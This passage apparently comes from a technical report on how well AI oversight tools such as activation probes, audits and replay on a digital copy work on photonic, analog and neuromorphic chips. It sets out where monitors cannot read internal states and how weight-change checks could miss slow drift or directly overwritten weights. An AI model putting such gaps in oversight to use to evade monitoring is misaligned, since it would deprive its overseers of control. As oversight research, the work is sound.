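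The same subtraction can also do the multiplication. In *Photonics for AI* (Englund, 2025), a set of lecture slides, the second beam carries a weight *w*, so the difference between the detectors is 2*xw*. The products for successive inputs add up to one result. The startup Opticore has built a 256-by-256 array of this kind. Hamerly's *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* reports the company's figures of up to 7 bits of precision at 20 billion samples per second. Such an array produces every result as an electrical signal.

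### Chips that return to electronics after each multiplication

Hybrid designs use light for the matrix multiplications and digital electronics for everything in between. According to *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks* (Pai, Sun and colleagues, Science, 2023), the electronics can send fresh light into each layer, which makes up for losses, and can move data around freely, as transformers require.

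Lightmatter, a US company, built the best-known example. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), the processor combines six chips in one package and runs unmodified networks, including the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet. The company reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second from 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* describes the design as modulating the inputs optically and adding up the results electronically. Lightmatter's account doesn't include the location of the converters. But BERT needs normalisation and softmax between its multiplications, so each layer's result almost certainly becomes digital before the next layer begins, in which case a monitor would only have to copy the residual stream.

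Lightmatter's figures for its hybrid processor work out to about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) give a figure of up to 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for the latest GPUs. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ, but it suggests that the hybrid did not yet save energy. Lightmatter presents the processor as research and says its current focus is on connecting chips with light.

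Q.ANT, a German company, demonstrated a language model on a photonic processor and an AMD GPU in November 2026. According to the company's press release on Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, an optical Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, replaced an attention layer. The processor connects to the server through PCI Express, which carries digital data, so software on the server could copy the numbers that enter and leave the processor.

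A Fourier transform combines its inputs with fixed weights. If it is the only step in a layer that mixes tokens, the layer has no attention weights for an overseer to study. This is due to the choice of model and would be true on any chip.

Q.ANT plans to sell systems with this processor in the second half of 2027. In June 2026 it announced a target of 30 times the energy efficiency of classical processors, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. The target applies to matrix operations "at the photonic circuit level", so it may not count the energy used by converters and the rest of the server.

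### A three-layer network in light

*Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues, 2022; later published in *Nature Photonics*) describes a chip that carries the activations of its hidden layers as light. The light passes through three meshes of six channels, with a row of six nonlinear units after each of the first two meshes, and takes about 435 trillionths of a second to cross the chip. The chip classified spoken vowels with 92.7% accuracy, matching a digital model with the same number of weights.

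Signals are digital only at the input and output, so none of the 12 hidden activations is digitised during normal use. Drivers with 16-bit precision set the amplitude and phase of the six inputs. After the third mesh, a receiver mixes the six outputs with reference light, and an 18-bit converter digitises the detector signals.

The chip nevertheless contains a detector for each internal activation. Each nonlinear unit sends part of its light to a photodiode, whose current adjusts a ring-shaped filter. The rest of the light passes through this filter, and the fraction transmitted depends on the brightness of the incoming light. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues read these photodiodes to calibrate the first two meshes. A similar chip could perhaps read them during use too, but they would measure the light's power but not its phase, and drawing off current could change how the unit behaves.

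How much such a readout adds to a chip's energy use, as a percentage, depends on how efficient the rest of the chip is. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues estimate that a fast amplifier after each photodiode would raise the energy of a nonlinear operation from 30 femtojoules to about 3 picojoules. They count two such operations per unit, so 12 amplifiers in their prototype would use about 72 picojoules per input. That would add only about 3% to the 2,100 or so picojoules that the prototype uses for multiplications, mostly for heaters that set the phases. A 256-channel version that they project would use about 5,500 picojoules without amplifiers, and its 512 amplifiers would add about 3,100, an increase of more than half. A slower amplifier used only for monitoring might need less energy.

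The team also trained the network without reading any hidden activations. They nudged all 132 adjustable settings in a random direction, measured the error at the output, nudged the settings the opposite way and measured again. They moved the settings in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated the process. Engineers who train a chip this way don't need to build internal readout for training.

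### The cost of a tap

A tap is a small branch that diverts some of the light in a channel to a detector. If taps divert 1% of the light at each of 32 layers and nothing amplifies it, about 72% (0.99³²) reaches the end.

The tapped light is also a noisier signal. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a detector receives *N* photons on average, the count typically varies by √*N*, which is called shot noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, the average divided by this variation, is therefore *N*/√*N* = √*N*. If the full beam delivers a million photons per reading, its ratio is 1,000. A 1% tap gets 10,000 photons, so its ratio is 100. To match the full beam, the detector would have to collect light for 100 times as long.

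| Light diverted at each layer | Light left after 32 layers | Tap's signal-to-noise ratio compared with the full beam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% |
| 1% | 72% | 10% |
| 3% | 38% | 17% |
| 10% | 3% | 32% |

A small tap may still be accurate enough for a probe. If the full beam has 10,000 photons, a 1% tap gets 100, which gives a reading with an error of about 10%. In the earlier calculation with 4,096 numbers, random error of that size almost never changed the probe's verdict on an example with a 1% margin. But amplifiers add noise that doesn't shrink when the light gets dimmer. Where that noise dominates, a 1% tap has a hundredth of the full beam's signal-to-noise ratio, rather than the tenth it has when photon noise dominates.

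On current chips, other losses are much larger than those from a tap. The chip of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues delivers a tenth of its light to the output. Each of its three layers passes about 56% of the light it receives, not counting the loss where the fibre meets the chip. A 1% tap would lower that share from 56.2% to 55.7%. Even without taps, 32 such layers would pass only one part in 100 million, so a network that deep would need amplification or fresh light whether or not it was monitored.

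### Experiments that measured light inside a mesh

The 2023 experiment by Pai and colleagues shows that engineers can build readout into a photonic mesh. They trained a small network on the chip using backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which sends errors backwards through the layers to work out how each setting should change. On their chip this requires the light's power at every phase shifter. They placed a tap that diverts 3% of the light next to each one and measured the power three times:

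1. They sent the input forward through the mesh.
2. They sent the error backward, also as light.
3. They sent a combination of the two forward.

If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the three powers at a phase shifter, the required change is proportional to $(p_3-p_1-p_2)/2$. The chip reached over 94% test accuracy on simple classification tasks.

In the 2022 preprint *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks*, an infrared camera above the chip read the taps. It could image only some of them at once, so a motor had to move it 15 times for each training step, and a run took up to 31 hours. In a commercial version, photodetectors on the chip would replace the camera. A monitor would also need far fewer taps than training does, because it could read each channel once, at the end of a mesh.

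Phase was harder to measure than power. On one task, accuracy on the training data was 87%. Replacing the measured phases with values from a digital simulation raised it to 95% and reduced the error in the calculated changes roughly tenfold.

Training on the chip could give manufacturers a commercial reason to include internal detectors, but those detectors wouldn't necessarily provide digital readings. Pai and colleagues also propose circuits that use the detector signals to adjust each phase shifter directly, to avoid converting the signals to digital form. Such a chip would have a detector at every tap, but a monitor would still need converters.

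In *Power monitoring in a feedforward photonic network using two output detectors*, Pai, Valdez and colleagues (2023) measured internal power without taps by changing one phase shifter at a time and reading two detectors at the output. The more light passes through a phase shifter, the more the output changes. In a three-channel mesh, the average error was about 3% of the average power in a channel. But the method disturbs the computation, so an operator would have to hold the input constant and give up normal output during the measurement. Phase shifters that work by heating can switch about 100,000 times per second, so a sweep through the 30 in a six-channel mesh would take about 0.3 milliseconds.

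A third kind of monitor uses light that the chip loses anyway. The surface of a silicon channel absorbs a little of the passing light, which makes the silicon conduct electricity slightly better. *Non-invasive light observer* (2013) describes electrodes that sense this change. *Non-invasive monitoring and control in silicon photonics by CMOS integrated electronics* (2014) reports that engineers can place such a monitor at any point without affecting the circuit. Pai, Valdez and colleagues disagree, saying that these monitors add some loss and make the circuit longer.

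Speed is a bigger limitation. *All-optical mode unscrambling on a silicon photonic chip* (2015) describes an interferometer mesh with these monitors built in, and reports that they were most sensitive at about 100 kilohertz. One cycle at that frequency lasts 10 microseconds, about 23,000 times as long as light takes to cross Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' chip. Unless the input stayed constant, the monitor would measure an average over thousands of inputs. An average might be good enough to check calibration, but not to flag one harmful request.

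### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft's analog optical computer, which Kalinin and colleagues describe, detects all its light after every multiplication, so a monitor wouldn't need a tap. It still doesn't digitise each result. The machine runs the same layer repeatedly, until its activations stop changing:

1. Sixteen tiny lamps shine with brightnesses that represent the activations.
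2. The light passes through pixels that hold 256 weights, and 16 detectors add up the products.
3. Analog circuits apply a nonlinear function, add the input and drive the lamps again.

To classify an image of a handwritten digit, a digital computer first reduces the image's 784 pixels to 16 numbers. The optical computer then settles after about nine passes of about 20 nanoseconds each, or about 180 nanoseconds in total. Converters digitize the 16 resulting voltages, and software uses them to choose one of the ten digits. Digital values therefore exist only before the first pass and after the activations settle.

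The prototype's converters sample every 160 nanoseconds, too slowly to distinguish one pass from the next. This limit comes from the choice of converter rather than the optics. The intermediate activations exist as voltages at known points, and converters that took at least 50 million samples per second could capture one value per pass.

The unrecorded passes could matter more in future models. Kalinin and colleagues expect repeated passes to let a model reason for longer before it answers, and they cite language models with billions of weights that work this way. A probe on the settled state could still examine the result of that reasoning, but no text or digital record would show the steps.

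They project that a version with 100 million weights would use 800 watts and perform 400 quadrillion operations per second, about 100 times as many per joule as leading GPUs. If its weights form a square matrix, it has 10,000 activations, and one pass takes half a nanosecond and 400 nanojoules. By Murmann's formula, digitising all the activations at 8 bits would add about 9 nanojoules, or 2%, though converters this fast would probably need more energy. The data volume would be a greater problem. Reading every pass would produce 20 terabytes per second, and reading even one pass in a hundred would average 200 gigabytes per second.

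## Neuromorphic chips: spikes, local state and learning on the chip

Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the brain but have little else in common. Most are digital, so their activations are exact numbers, without the noise of analog memory or the signal loss of optical chips. Reading them can still be slow, because the numbers sit in many small memories spread across the chip, with few routes out. Some can also change their own weights during use, so an audit may be out of date.

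Most neuromorphic chips are still research devices. Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. Tan's benchmark is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

### A spiking neuron, step by step

A spiking neuron keeps a running total called its membrane voltage. At each time step it loses part of the total and adds its weighted inputs. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to and resets to zero. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, give the equations for Intel's Loihi 2 chip. Without a constant term and a gradual decay of the input, they reduce to

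$$v[t]=(1-d)\,v[t-1]+I[t]$$

where *v*[*t*] is the voltage at step *t*, *d* is the share lost at each step and *I*[*t*] is the weighted input. Suppose *d* is 0.5 and the threshold is 5.

| Input | Voltage at steps 1 to 6, before any reset | Steps with a spike | Spikes in six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at every step | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.88, 3.94 | None | 0 |
| 3 at every step | 3, 4.5, 5.25, 3, 4.5, 5.25 | 3, 6 | 2 |
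| 4 at every step | 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 3 |
| 6 at steps 2 and 6, otherwise 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 2, 6 | 2 |

The voltage, the spike times and the firing rate all depend on the input, so any of them could count as an activation. A steady input of 3 and two bursts of 6 produce the same rate but different spike times. Only the voltage distinguishes a steady input of 2 from no input. Spikes are enough for monitoring what other neurons receive, because nothing else leaves the neuron. Predicting what the neuron will do next also requires the voltage, because one more input of 3 makes it fire from 4.5 but not from zero.

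Recording only spikes can miss much of a network's activity. Rosen and colleagues simulated the 302 neurons of a small worm on one Loihi 2 chip and stimulated two neurons that sense touch. Only those two fired, but 18 had a nonzero voltage, so a record of spikes alone would have missed the other 16.

Some networks use voltages or spikes more like ordinary activations. *Toward stochastic neural computing* (2023) describes a network on the first Loihi chip whose answer is the output neuron with the highest voltage. On Loihi 2, a spike can carry a number of up to 32 bits, according to *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021).

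### Recording from Loihi 2

Loihi 2 divides its neurons among 128 cores, each with its own memory, and has six small conventional processors that handle input and output. Intel's software includes recording tools called probes, which copy values out of the chip but don't classify them. *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) lists what these tools could read on the first Loihi: spikes, voltages, input currents, connection weights and each connection's traces of recent activity. It also warns that recording affects the chip's performance.

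Reading many values at once is harder. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of a fruit fly's brain, with about 138,000 neurons, on 12 chips. Each chip held about 11,500 neurons but had only 992 spike counters, of which 224 could also store a number sent with the spike. The team gave each core one of these 224 counters and had every spike carry its neuron's index. If two neurons on a core fired in the same time step, the counter counted both spikes but kept only the latest index. Fewer than 0.1% of spikes lost their index this way.

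The loss was small because only about 0.3% of the neurons were active. Each core held about 96 neurons, and the highest firing rate in the team's speed tests was 40 times per second. If all the neurons in a core fired independently at that rate, the same method would lose the identity of about 17% of spikes with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and about 75% with steps of 1 millisecond.

The counters also slowed the chips significantly, because the cores had to synchronise with the conventional processors. Wang and colleagues therefore left them off when they measured speed. Without the counters, the chips took 54 milliseconds to simulate one second of activity, compared with 4.4 seconds for a conventional simulator. A newer method sends spikes out over Ethernet without holding up the chip, though it was not yet generally available in August 2025.

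Recording voltages would involve far more data than recording spikes. In one simulated second, the fly model's neurons produce only about 12,000 spikes, but the model updates 138,000 voltages 10,000 times each, for a total of 1.4 billion values. At the measured speed, copying every voltage would mean exporting 26 billion values per second. An overseer of a large network would have to record only spikes, or choose a few neurons beforehand.

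### Neurons made of software, analog circuits and nanowires

SpiNNaker2 simulates each neuron in software. Wang and colleagues describe the SpiNNaker chips as ARM processors, the family used in phones, joined by a network designed for spikes. A neuron's membrane voltage is therefore a variable in a processor's memory, and a program can save it like any other variable. Saving many voltages takes memory, and sending them off the chip competes with other traffic.

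BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has analog neurons that send their spikes as digital messages. Reading the neurons' voltages therefore requires an analog-to-digital converter, but reading their spikes does not. The circuits run about a thousand times faster than biological neurons, so a change that takes 10 milliseconds in a brain takes 10 microseconds on the chip. Sampling all 512 neurons once per microsecond at 8 bits would produce 512 megabytes per second.

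Self-assembled nanowire networks are much harder to read. Researchers make one by putting a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on a surface, where the wires settle into a random tangle. Electrical signals pass through the junctions where wires cross and can change how well a junction conducts, or even break and reconnect a wire. *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2023) puts the size of such a network at about 160 million nodes. With a thousand electrical contacts, an overseer would have one for every 160,000 nodes. No two networks have the same wiring, so a map of one doesn't help an overseer read another.

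But nanowire networks can't yet do much. Rager and Webster knew of no training method that works only by changing the junctions and wires, and they note that current networks mostly have short-term memory. In one common approach, reservoir computing, the network stays untrained and a conventional layer learns to interpret the signals at its contacts. A monitor could at least read the same signals as that layer.

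### What researchers have learned from spikes

Some interpretability research on spiking computation existed, although Rager and Webster also wrote that they were not aware of any. In *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks Using Inter-Spike Intervals*, Kim and Panda (2021) made heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a spiking classifier's output, giving more weight to spikes that followed each other closely.

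Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that making such a heatmap would require correlating spikes across millions of neurons and that the result would be "unintelligible in human time". That seems too strong for small image classifiers, though Kim and Panda's results don't show that the method would work on a network with millions of neurons.

Models of real brains allow causal experiments. Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar-detecting neurons in the fly model, then compared the resulting activity of a few hundred neurons with a reference simulation. Rosen and colleagues stimulated the worm's touch neurons to infer how it would move. Biologists already know what many of these neurons do, which makes their activity easier to interpret than activity in a network trained from scratch, where the neurons' functions aren't known in advance.

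Linear probes should also work on spiking networks. If a neuron's voltage never leaks or resets, it is a weighted sum of the spikes the neuron has received, and a linear probe on spike counts computes the same kind of sum. But a probe on counts would miss any property that the network encodes in the timing of its spikes. None of the studies described here tested whether a probe could detect harmful intent or deception in a spiking network.

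### NorthPole is digital, clocked and not event-driven

The cores in IBM's NorthPole do ordinary vector and matrix arithmetic, as The Next Platform reported after the chip's launch in 2023, though writers often group it with spiking chips. *Memory Is All You Need*, a 2024 review, mistakenly calls NorthPole analog and says it has 35 million phase-change memory devices, which is the number on IBM's analog speech chip, also from 2023.

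IBM's NorthPole runs on a clock, and its sequence of operations doesn't depend on the data. IBM's paper in *Science*, as quoted by The Next Platform, calls this "data-independent branching". *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024) lists "stall-free, deterministic control" among the chip's ten design principles. These papers contradict Kashif and colleagues, who describe NorthPole as event-driven, which would mean that it computes only when a spike or other event arrives.

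The mistake affects their argument about regulation. Kashif and colleagues say that event-driven chips escape rules based on counting arithmetic operations, and they estimate that NorthPole needs about a hundredth of the operations of Nvidia's H100. But IBM does report NorthPole's speed in operations: 60 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for a rack of 288 cards, or about 208 trillion per card (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*). In the benchmark that Kashif and colleagues cite, NorthPole and the H100 ran the same language model with 3 billion weights, so they needed roughly the same number of operations per token. NorthPole's operations use integers, which a rule written for floating-point arithmetic might not count. But the legal thresholds apply to training, and developers train NorthPole's models on GPUs.

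The benchmark comes from *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024). In its best-known result, NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100, with 16 NorthPole cards serving 28 users at once and the H100 serving one user.

| Hardware | Users at once | Tokens per joule | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
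| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 42.2 | 1.0 ms |
| H100 | 1 | 0.58 | 2.5 ms |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 ms |
| L4, a smaller Nvidia GPU | 64 | 19.2 | 46.3 ms |

NorthPole's advantage over the H100 shrinks to about 9 times when the H100 serves 16 users. Its advantage over the L4 is 2.2 times, though the L4 is much slower for each user. NorthPole also used 4-bit activations, while the GPUs used 16-bit ones.

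### Where NorthPole's activations can be read

NorthPole saves energy by keeping weights and intermediate activations in 224 megabytes of memory on the chip. During inference, only inputs and outputs move on or off it. *Breakthrough edge AI inference performance using NorthPole in 3U VPX form factor* (Akopyan, Risk et al., 2024) describes a "Put–Run–Get" model in which the host computer puts an input such as an image on the chip, the chip runs the whole network, and the host gets the result. The host doesn't start each layer separately, so it has no natural point to attach a hook. If a network fits on one chip, the host can't read its hidden activations unless developers can compile a version that outputs them.

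This matters most for equipment outside data centres. Akopyan, Risk and colleagues built a compact board for rugged systems, such as those in defence and aerospace. To save space, they left out the connections to the chip's test pins. Modha, who leads IBM's work on brain-inspired computing, said in June 2026 that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had flight-tested an IBM AI processor.

Language models are easier to monitor because they need many chips. DeBole and colleagues run IBM's Granite 3.3, with 8 billion weights and 40 layers, on 84 cards in six servers, using two cards per layer and four for the output. Cards in the same server pass activations directly to each other, but ordinary software relays them between servers. If the layers fill the servers in order, 16 cards to each, this software handles the residual stream after layers 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40. Layer 16 is 40% of the way through the model,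 about the same relative depth as the layer McKenzie and colleagues chose for their high-stakes probe. An operator could perhaps run a probe there without changing any hardware.

Reading every layer also looks feasible. Appuswamy and colleagues describe a second route, in which each card writes its output to the host's memory instead of sending it directly to the next card. Their 3-billion-weight model has 14 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token, and it generates 28,356 tokens per second. Sending every layer's output to the host at 16 bits per number would take about 3.3 gigabytes per second, or 1.3% of the server's capacity for such transfers, not counting the data from processing prompts. Going through the host's memory would add some delay to each token.

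### Do neuromorphic systems resist every kind of audit?

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic systems resist all three common kinds of audit. In a black-box audit, the auditor supplies inputs and examines the outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor also inspects weights and activations. A documentary audit covers the training data and development process. Their main reason is that the systems' weights constantly change, but this applies only to chips that learn during use.

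| Audit | Digital chip with fixed weights | Chip that learns during use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Works much as on a GPU | Results go out of date, and the test itself may change the weights |
| White-box | The developer has an exact copy of the weights; activations depend on the chip's readout | Each reading of the weights is a snapshot |
| Documentary | Training records can be complete | Records from before release omit what the chip learned later |

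Chips with fixed weights can give very repeatable results. When Rosen and colleagues ran their worm model with 25 random seeds, the spikes and voltages were the same every time. Auditors of spiking chips still need to reset the voltages between tests, because leftover voltage can change the next result.

Many neuromorphic systems have fixed weights. The NorthPole benchmark's software loads the trained weights once, before use, and leaves them in place, although Kashif and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence of continuous learning. The fly model's weights are also fixed, so its designers could let connections with equal weights share storage, and the whole model fit on 12 chips. A different layout, which didn't rely on this sharing, needed 20 chips and required cutting the number of inputs to some neurons.

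The argument is much stronger for on-chip learning, which Loihi 2 supports. One method it can use is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which typically strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. If learning strengthens a connection in the earlier example so that the same signal delivers an input of 4 instead of 3, the neuron fires three times in six steps instead of twice. A probe trained on the old firing rates may then misread the new ones, and a copy of the model made before the change no longer matches the model on the chip.

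Auditors can deal with part of this problem. If the operator can switch learning off, a black-box test won't alter the weights. The recording tools on the first Loihi could also read weights, which contradicts the claim that changes to the weights are inherently difficult to record. But devices that learn in different homes become different models, so auditing one reveals little about the others. Documentation is even harder, because a complete record would have to include everything each device learned from. For a health monitor, that could mean storing a patient's private data.

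Nanowire networks can be hard to audit with white-box methods even when they aren't learning, because no electrical contact reaches most of the network.

### The weight-change ratio

To track learning without exporting the weights, Kashif and colleagues propose a weight-change ratio, as part of a wider call for governance functions in hardware. They say that many neuromorphic chips can set a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection, though they don't name one that does. The ratio is

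$$\text{WTR}=\frac{\Delta W_{\text{flags}}}{W_{\text{total}}}$$

where the numerator is the number of weights that changed during a set number of inferences and the denominator is the total number of weights. If 500 of a million weights change during 1,000 inferences, the ratio is 0.05%. If it jumps to 3%, the device may be adapting to new surroundings or someone may be tampering with it, and the operator could restrict it until someone has checked.

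The ratio is cheap to log, but it could miss important changes:

- **Slow drift.** If a different 500 weights change in each period, all million will have changed after 2 million inferences, although the ratio never rises above 0.05%. At one inference per second, that takes 23 days.
- **Small changes with large effects.** In the earlier example, a neuron with an input of 2 never fires. Raising that input to 3 makes it fire regularly, yet only one weight in a million may have changed.
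- **Changes outside the weights.** Lowering the same neuron's threshold from 5 to 3 would also make it fire.
- **Direct overwriting.** Someone who loads new weights onto the chip doesn't use the learning rule, so the flags may stay off.

The ratio of changed weights to all weights can also raise false alarms, since a tiny adjustment to every weight gives a ratio of 100%. Measuring how far the weights have moved from an approved version would avoid some of these errors. For example, if the approved weights (2, 3, 4) become (3, 3, 4), the ratio is 33% and the change is 19% of the length of the original vector. If they become (2.01, 3.01, 4.01), the ratio is 100% but the change is only 0.3%. Measuring distance would catch slow drift and overwritten weights, but it requires reading the weights, which an operator could do while the device is idle. It still gives every weight equal importance,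 so the operator should also rerun a fixed set of test inputs, with learning switched off, to see whether the device's behaviour has changed.

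## Running a digital copy of the model as a substitute

Even if nobody can read a chip's activations, the operator can often run the same model on a GPU. The operator could then give this digital copy the chip's conversations and read the copy's activations with an ordinary hook. The argument for this substitute has four premises:

1. The weights exist in digital form.
2. The operator has a log of the chip's inputs and outputs.
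3. The copy's activations are close enough to the chip's.
4. The monitor's verdict can wait.

The first premise holds for most of the chips described so far, because developers train the model on GPUs and then load the finished weights. But the copy has to use the same weights as the chip. Appuswamy and colleagues rounded most of their NorthPole model to 4 bits and then trained it on another 8.5 billion tokens. The 16-bit original therefore has different activations, even though it scores within a percentage point of the retrained model on a coding test.

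Logging text takes little space. At 4 bytes per token, a conversation of 4,000 tokens fills 16 kilobytes, while the activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B for the same conversation fill 66 megabytes. The log must include all of the model's input, including system prompts and tool results. Some sensors would have no digital input to log. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, suggest a low-power circuit, coupled to a microphone, that recognises particular words before the sound is converted to digital form. To log that circuit's input, an operator would have to add the analog-to-digital converter that the design leaves out.

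### Replaying the logged text

The copy shouldn't write its own answer to the logged prompt, because small numerical differences soon lead to different text, and a monitor would then be judging an answer that the chip never produced. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared BF16 with FP16 and found different outputs for 64 to 70% of coding prompts. Outside the Qwen family of models, the first difference came after a median of 34 to 50 tokens.

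In a replay, the operator feeds the copy the prompt and the chip's answer as one input. At each position the copy reads the token the chip produced, even if the copy would have produced a different one. Khatri recommends this kind of re-encoding for monitors that read generated text.

Replay is also faster than generation, which needs a separate pass for every token. In a replay all the tokens are known, so the GPU can process them in parallel, as it does with a prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking that a provider runs the model it advertises, puts the throughput gain at three to five times.

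### How close the copy comes to the chip

If the original chip is digital, the copy can be exact. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes an emulator that reproduces the rounding of particular GPUs. In tests on single blocks of Qwen3-4B, it matched every intermediate value of a feed-forward block on four types of GPU, and it matched all 71 million values of an attention block with 4,000 tokens. An emulator for NorthPole or a chip with fixed weights should be feasible too, given enough documentation of how the chip rounds and in what order it adds.

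Programming errors and drift make an analog chip harder to copy. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, language models without correction fell to near-chance accuracy in most settings. A digital copy of such a model would still work well, so its activations would be poor evidence of the chip's. Karfakis and Gupta's correction, which restores most of the lost accuracy in larger models, should bring the chip's activations closer to the copy's.

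Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. If a chip and its copy each answer 70% of questions correctly, they could still disagree on up to 60% of them. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports two figures for a small image classifier: how often the chip was right, and how often it gave the same answer as the software, right or wrong. The second figure is more useful for replay, but it compares only outputs.

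How much a mismatch between the chip and the copy matters depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A probe for requests to write malware classifies the text, which is the same for both. Here the copy may be better than a direct readout, because developers trained the probe on the copy's noise-free activations and one threshold works for every chip. The copy is less useful for explaining why the chip did something. In simulations by Büchel and colleagues, analog noise made Phi-3-mini refuse fewer harmful requests. If a chip answers such a request because of noise, the copy's activations at the end of the prompt might still show a model about to refuse.

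The operator can detect some of these cases from the log by comparing the chip's token at each position with the one the copy would have chosen. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so Karvonen and colleagues have both sides use the same random seed. In their tests on GPUs, more than 98% of tokens then matched, and 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had rounded the weights to 4 bits. This check doesn't require reading the chip's internal activations. A falling match rate could mean that the chip has drifted or that someone has changed the model. But analog noise would also lower the match rate when nothing is wrong, which would make small changes harder to notice. Karvonen and colleagues saw a mild version of this with a Qwen model, where ordinary differences between two types of GPU partly hid a small change in the sampling settings.

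### Copying one particular chip

A closer copy would include the errors of the individual chip. Programming errors stay the same between inputs, so an operator could in principle measure them once and add them to the copy. Drift then makes the measurement out of date. Petropoulos, Boybat and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Emulation of Memristive Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Computing*, model the drift of phase-change memory as

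$$G(t)=G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

where *G* is a device's conductance, *t* is the time since programming, *t*₀ is the time of the first measurement and *ν* is an exponent that varies between devices. They used an average exponent of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 27 hours, a device with the average exponent has half the conductance it had after one second. With an exponent of 0.04 it has 63%, and with 0.08 it has 40%. One gain setting can correct the average loss but not the differences between devices.

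The emulator started from the measured conductances of about 400,000 devices, which held a small network for recognising handwritten digits. It tracked the network's average accuracy well for more than 27 hours. But it drew each device's exponent at random, so it reproduced the behaviour of a typical chip rather than the activations of the particular chip measured. To reproduce those activations, an operator would have to keep measuring the devices. Chips that check each device while programming it already contain circuits for this. The copy would still not reproduce random read noise, because that noise leaves no record.

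### What replay costs

If the operator replays a share *s* of the traffic, and the copy uses *R* times as much energy per token as the chip, the energy that replay adds, as a fraction of the chip's own use, is

$$\text{added energy}=s\times R$$

In one comparison, NorthPole was 73 times as energy-efficient as an H100. At that ratio, replaying 1% of NorthPole's traffic on an H100 would add 73% to energy use, and replaying all of it would eliminate the energy savings. But the H100 in that comparison served only one user at a time, which is about the least efficient way to use a GPU.

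The comparison also assumes that the GPU always draws its rated 700 watts, because Appuswamy and colleagues had no instruments to measure its power at each batch size. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured only 150 to 215 watts on an H200, a newer GPU with the same rating, while it generated 1,000 tokens for one user. If the H100 drew as little, NorthPole's advantage would be about 16- to 22-fold.

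Replay avoids most of the inefficiency because the GPU reads each weight once and applies it to many tokens. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports the energy used by Llama-3.2-1B on an H200 running 16 requests at a time, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The batch used 1.19 kilojoules when each answer was 10 tokens long and 5.93 kilojoules when each was 512. These figures work out to about 590 millijoules for each generated token and 17 for each prompt token. A replay uses roughly the lower amount for every token in the conversation, including those the model originally generated.

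For models with about 4 billion weights, Ma and colleagues measured 10.1 to 13.9 millijoules per prompt token when processing 32 prompts at a time. NorthPole uses about 24 millijoules per generated token in a benchmark with 1,024 prompt tokens and 1,024 generated tokens per user. A replay has to process both the prompt and the generated tokens, so it handles two tokens for every generated one and uses up to 28 millijoules, which makes *R* about 1.2.

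| Copy runs on | *R* compared with NorthPole | Replaying 1% adds |
|---|---|---|
| H100, generating for one user | 73 | 73% |
| H100, generating for 16 users | 8.8 | 9% |
| L4, generating for 64 users | 2.2 | 2% |
| H200, replaying 32 conversations at once | About 1.2 | About 1% |

The last row is a rough estimate, since the models and GPUs differ. The much smaller model that Vellaisamy and colleagues tested used slightly more energy per prompt token, so the software evidently matters a lot. Even if the estimate is five times too low, replaying 1% would add only about 6%.

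Batches don't have to be large if the conversations are long. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that, for 10-token answers, batching 16 requests cut energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when prompts were about 500 tokens long, but only by a factor of 1.2 when they were about 4,000. This is probably because one long prompt already keeps the GPU busy.

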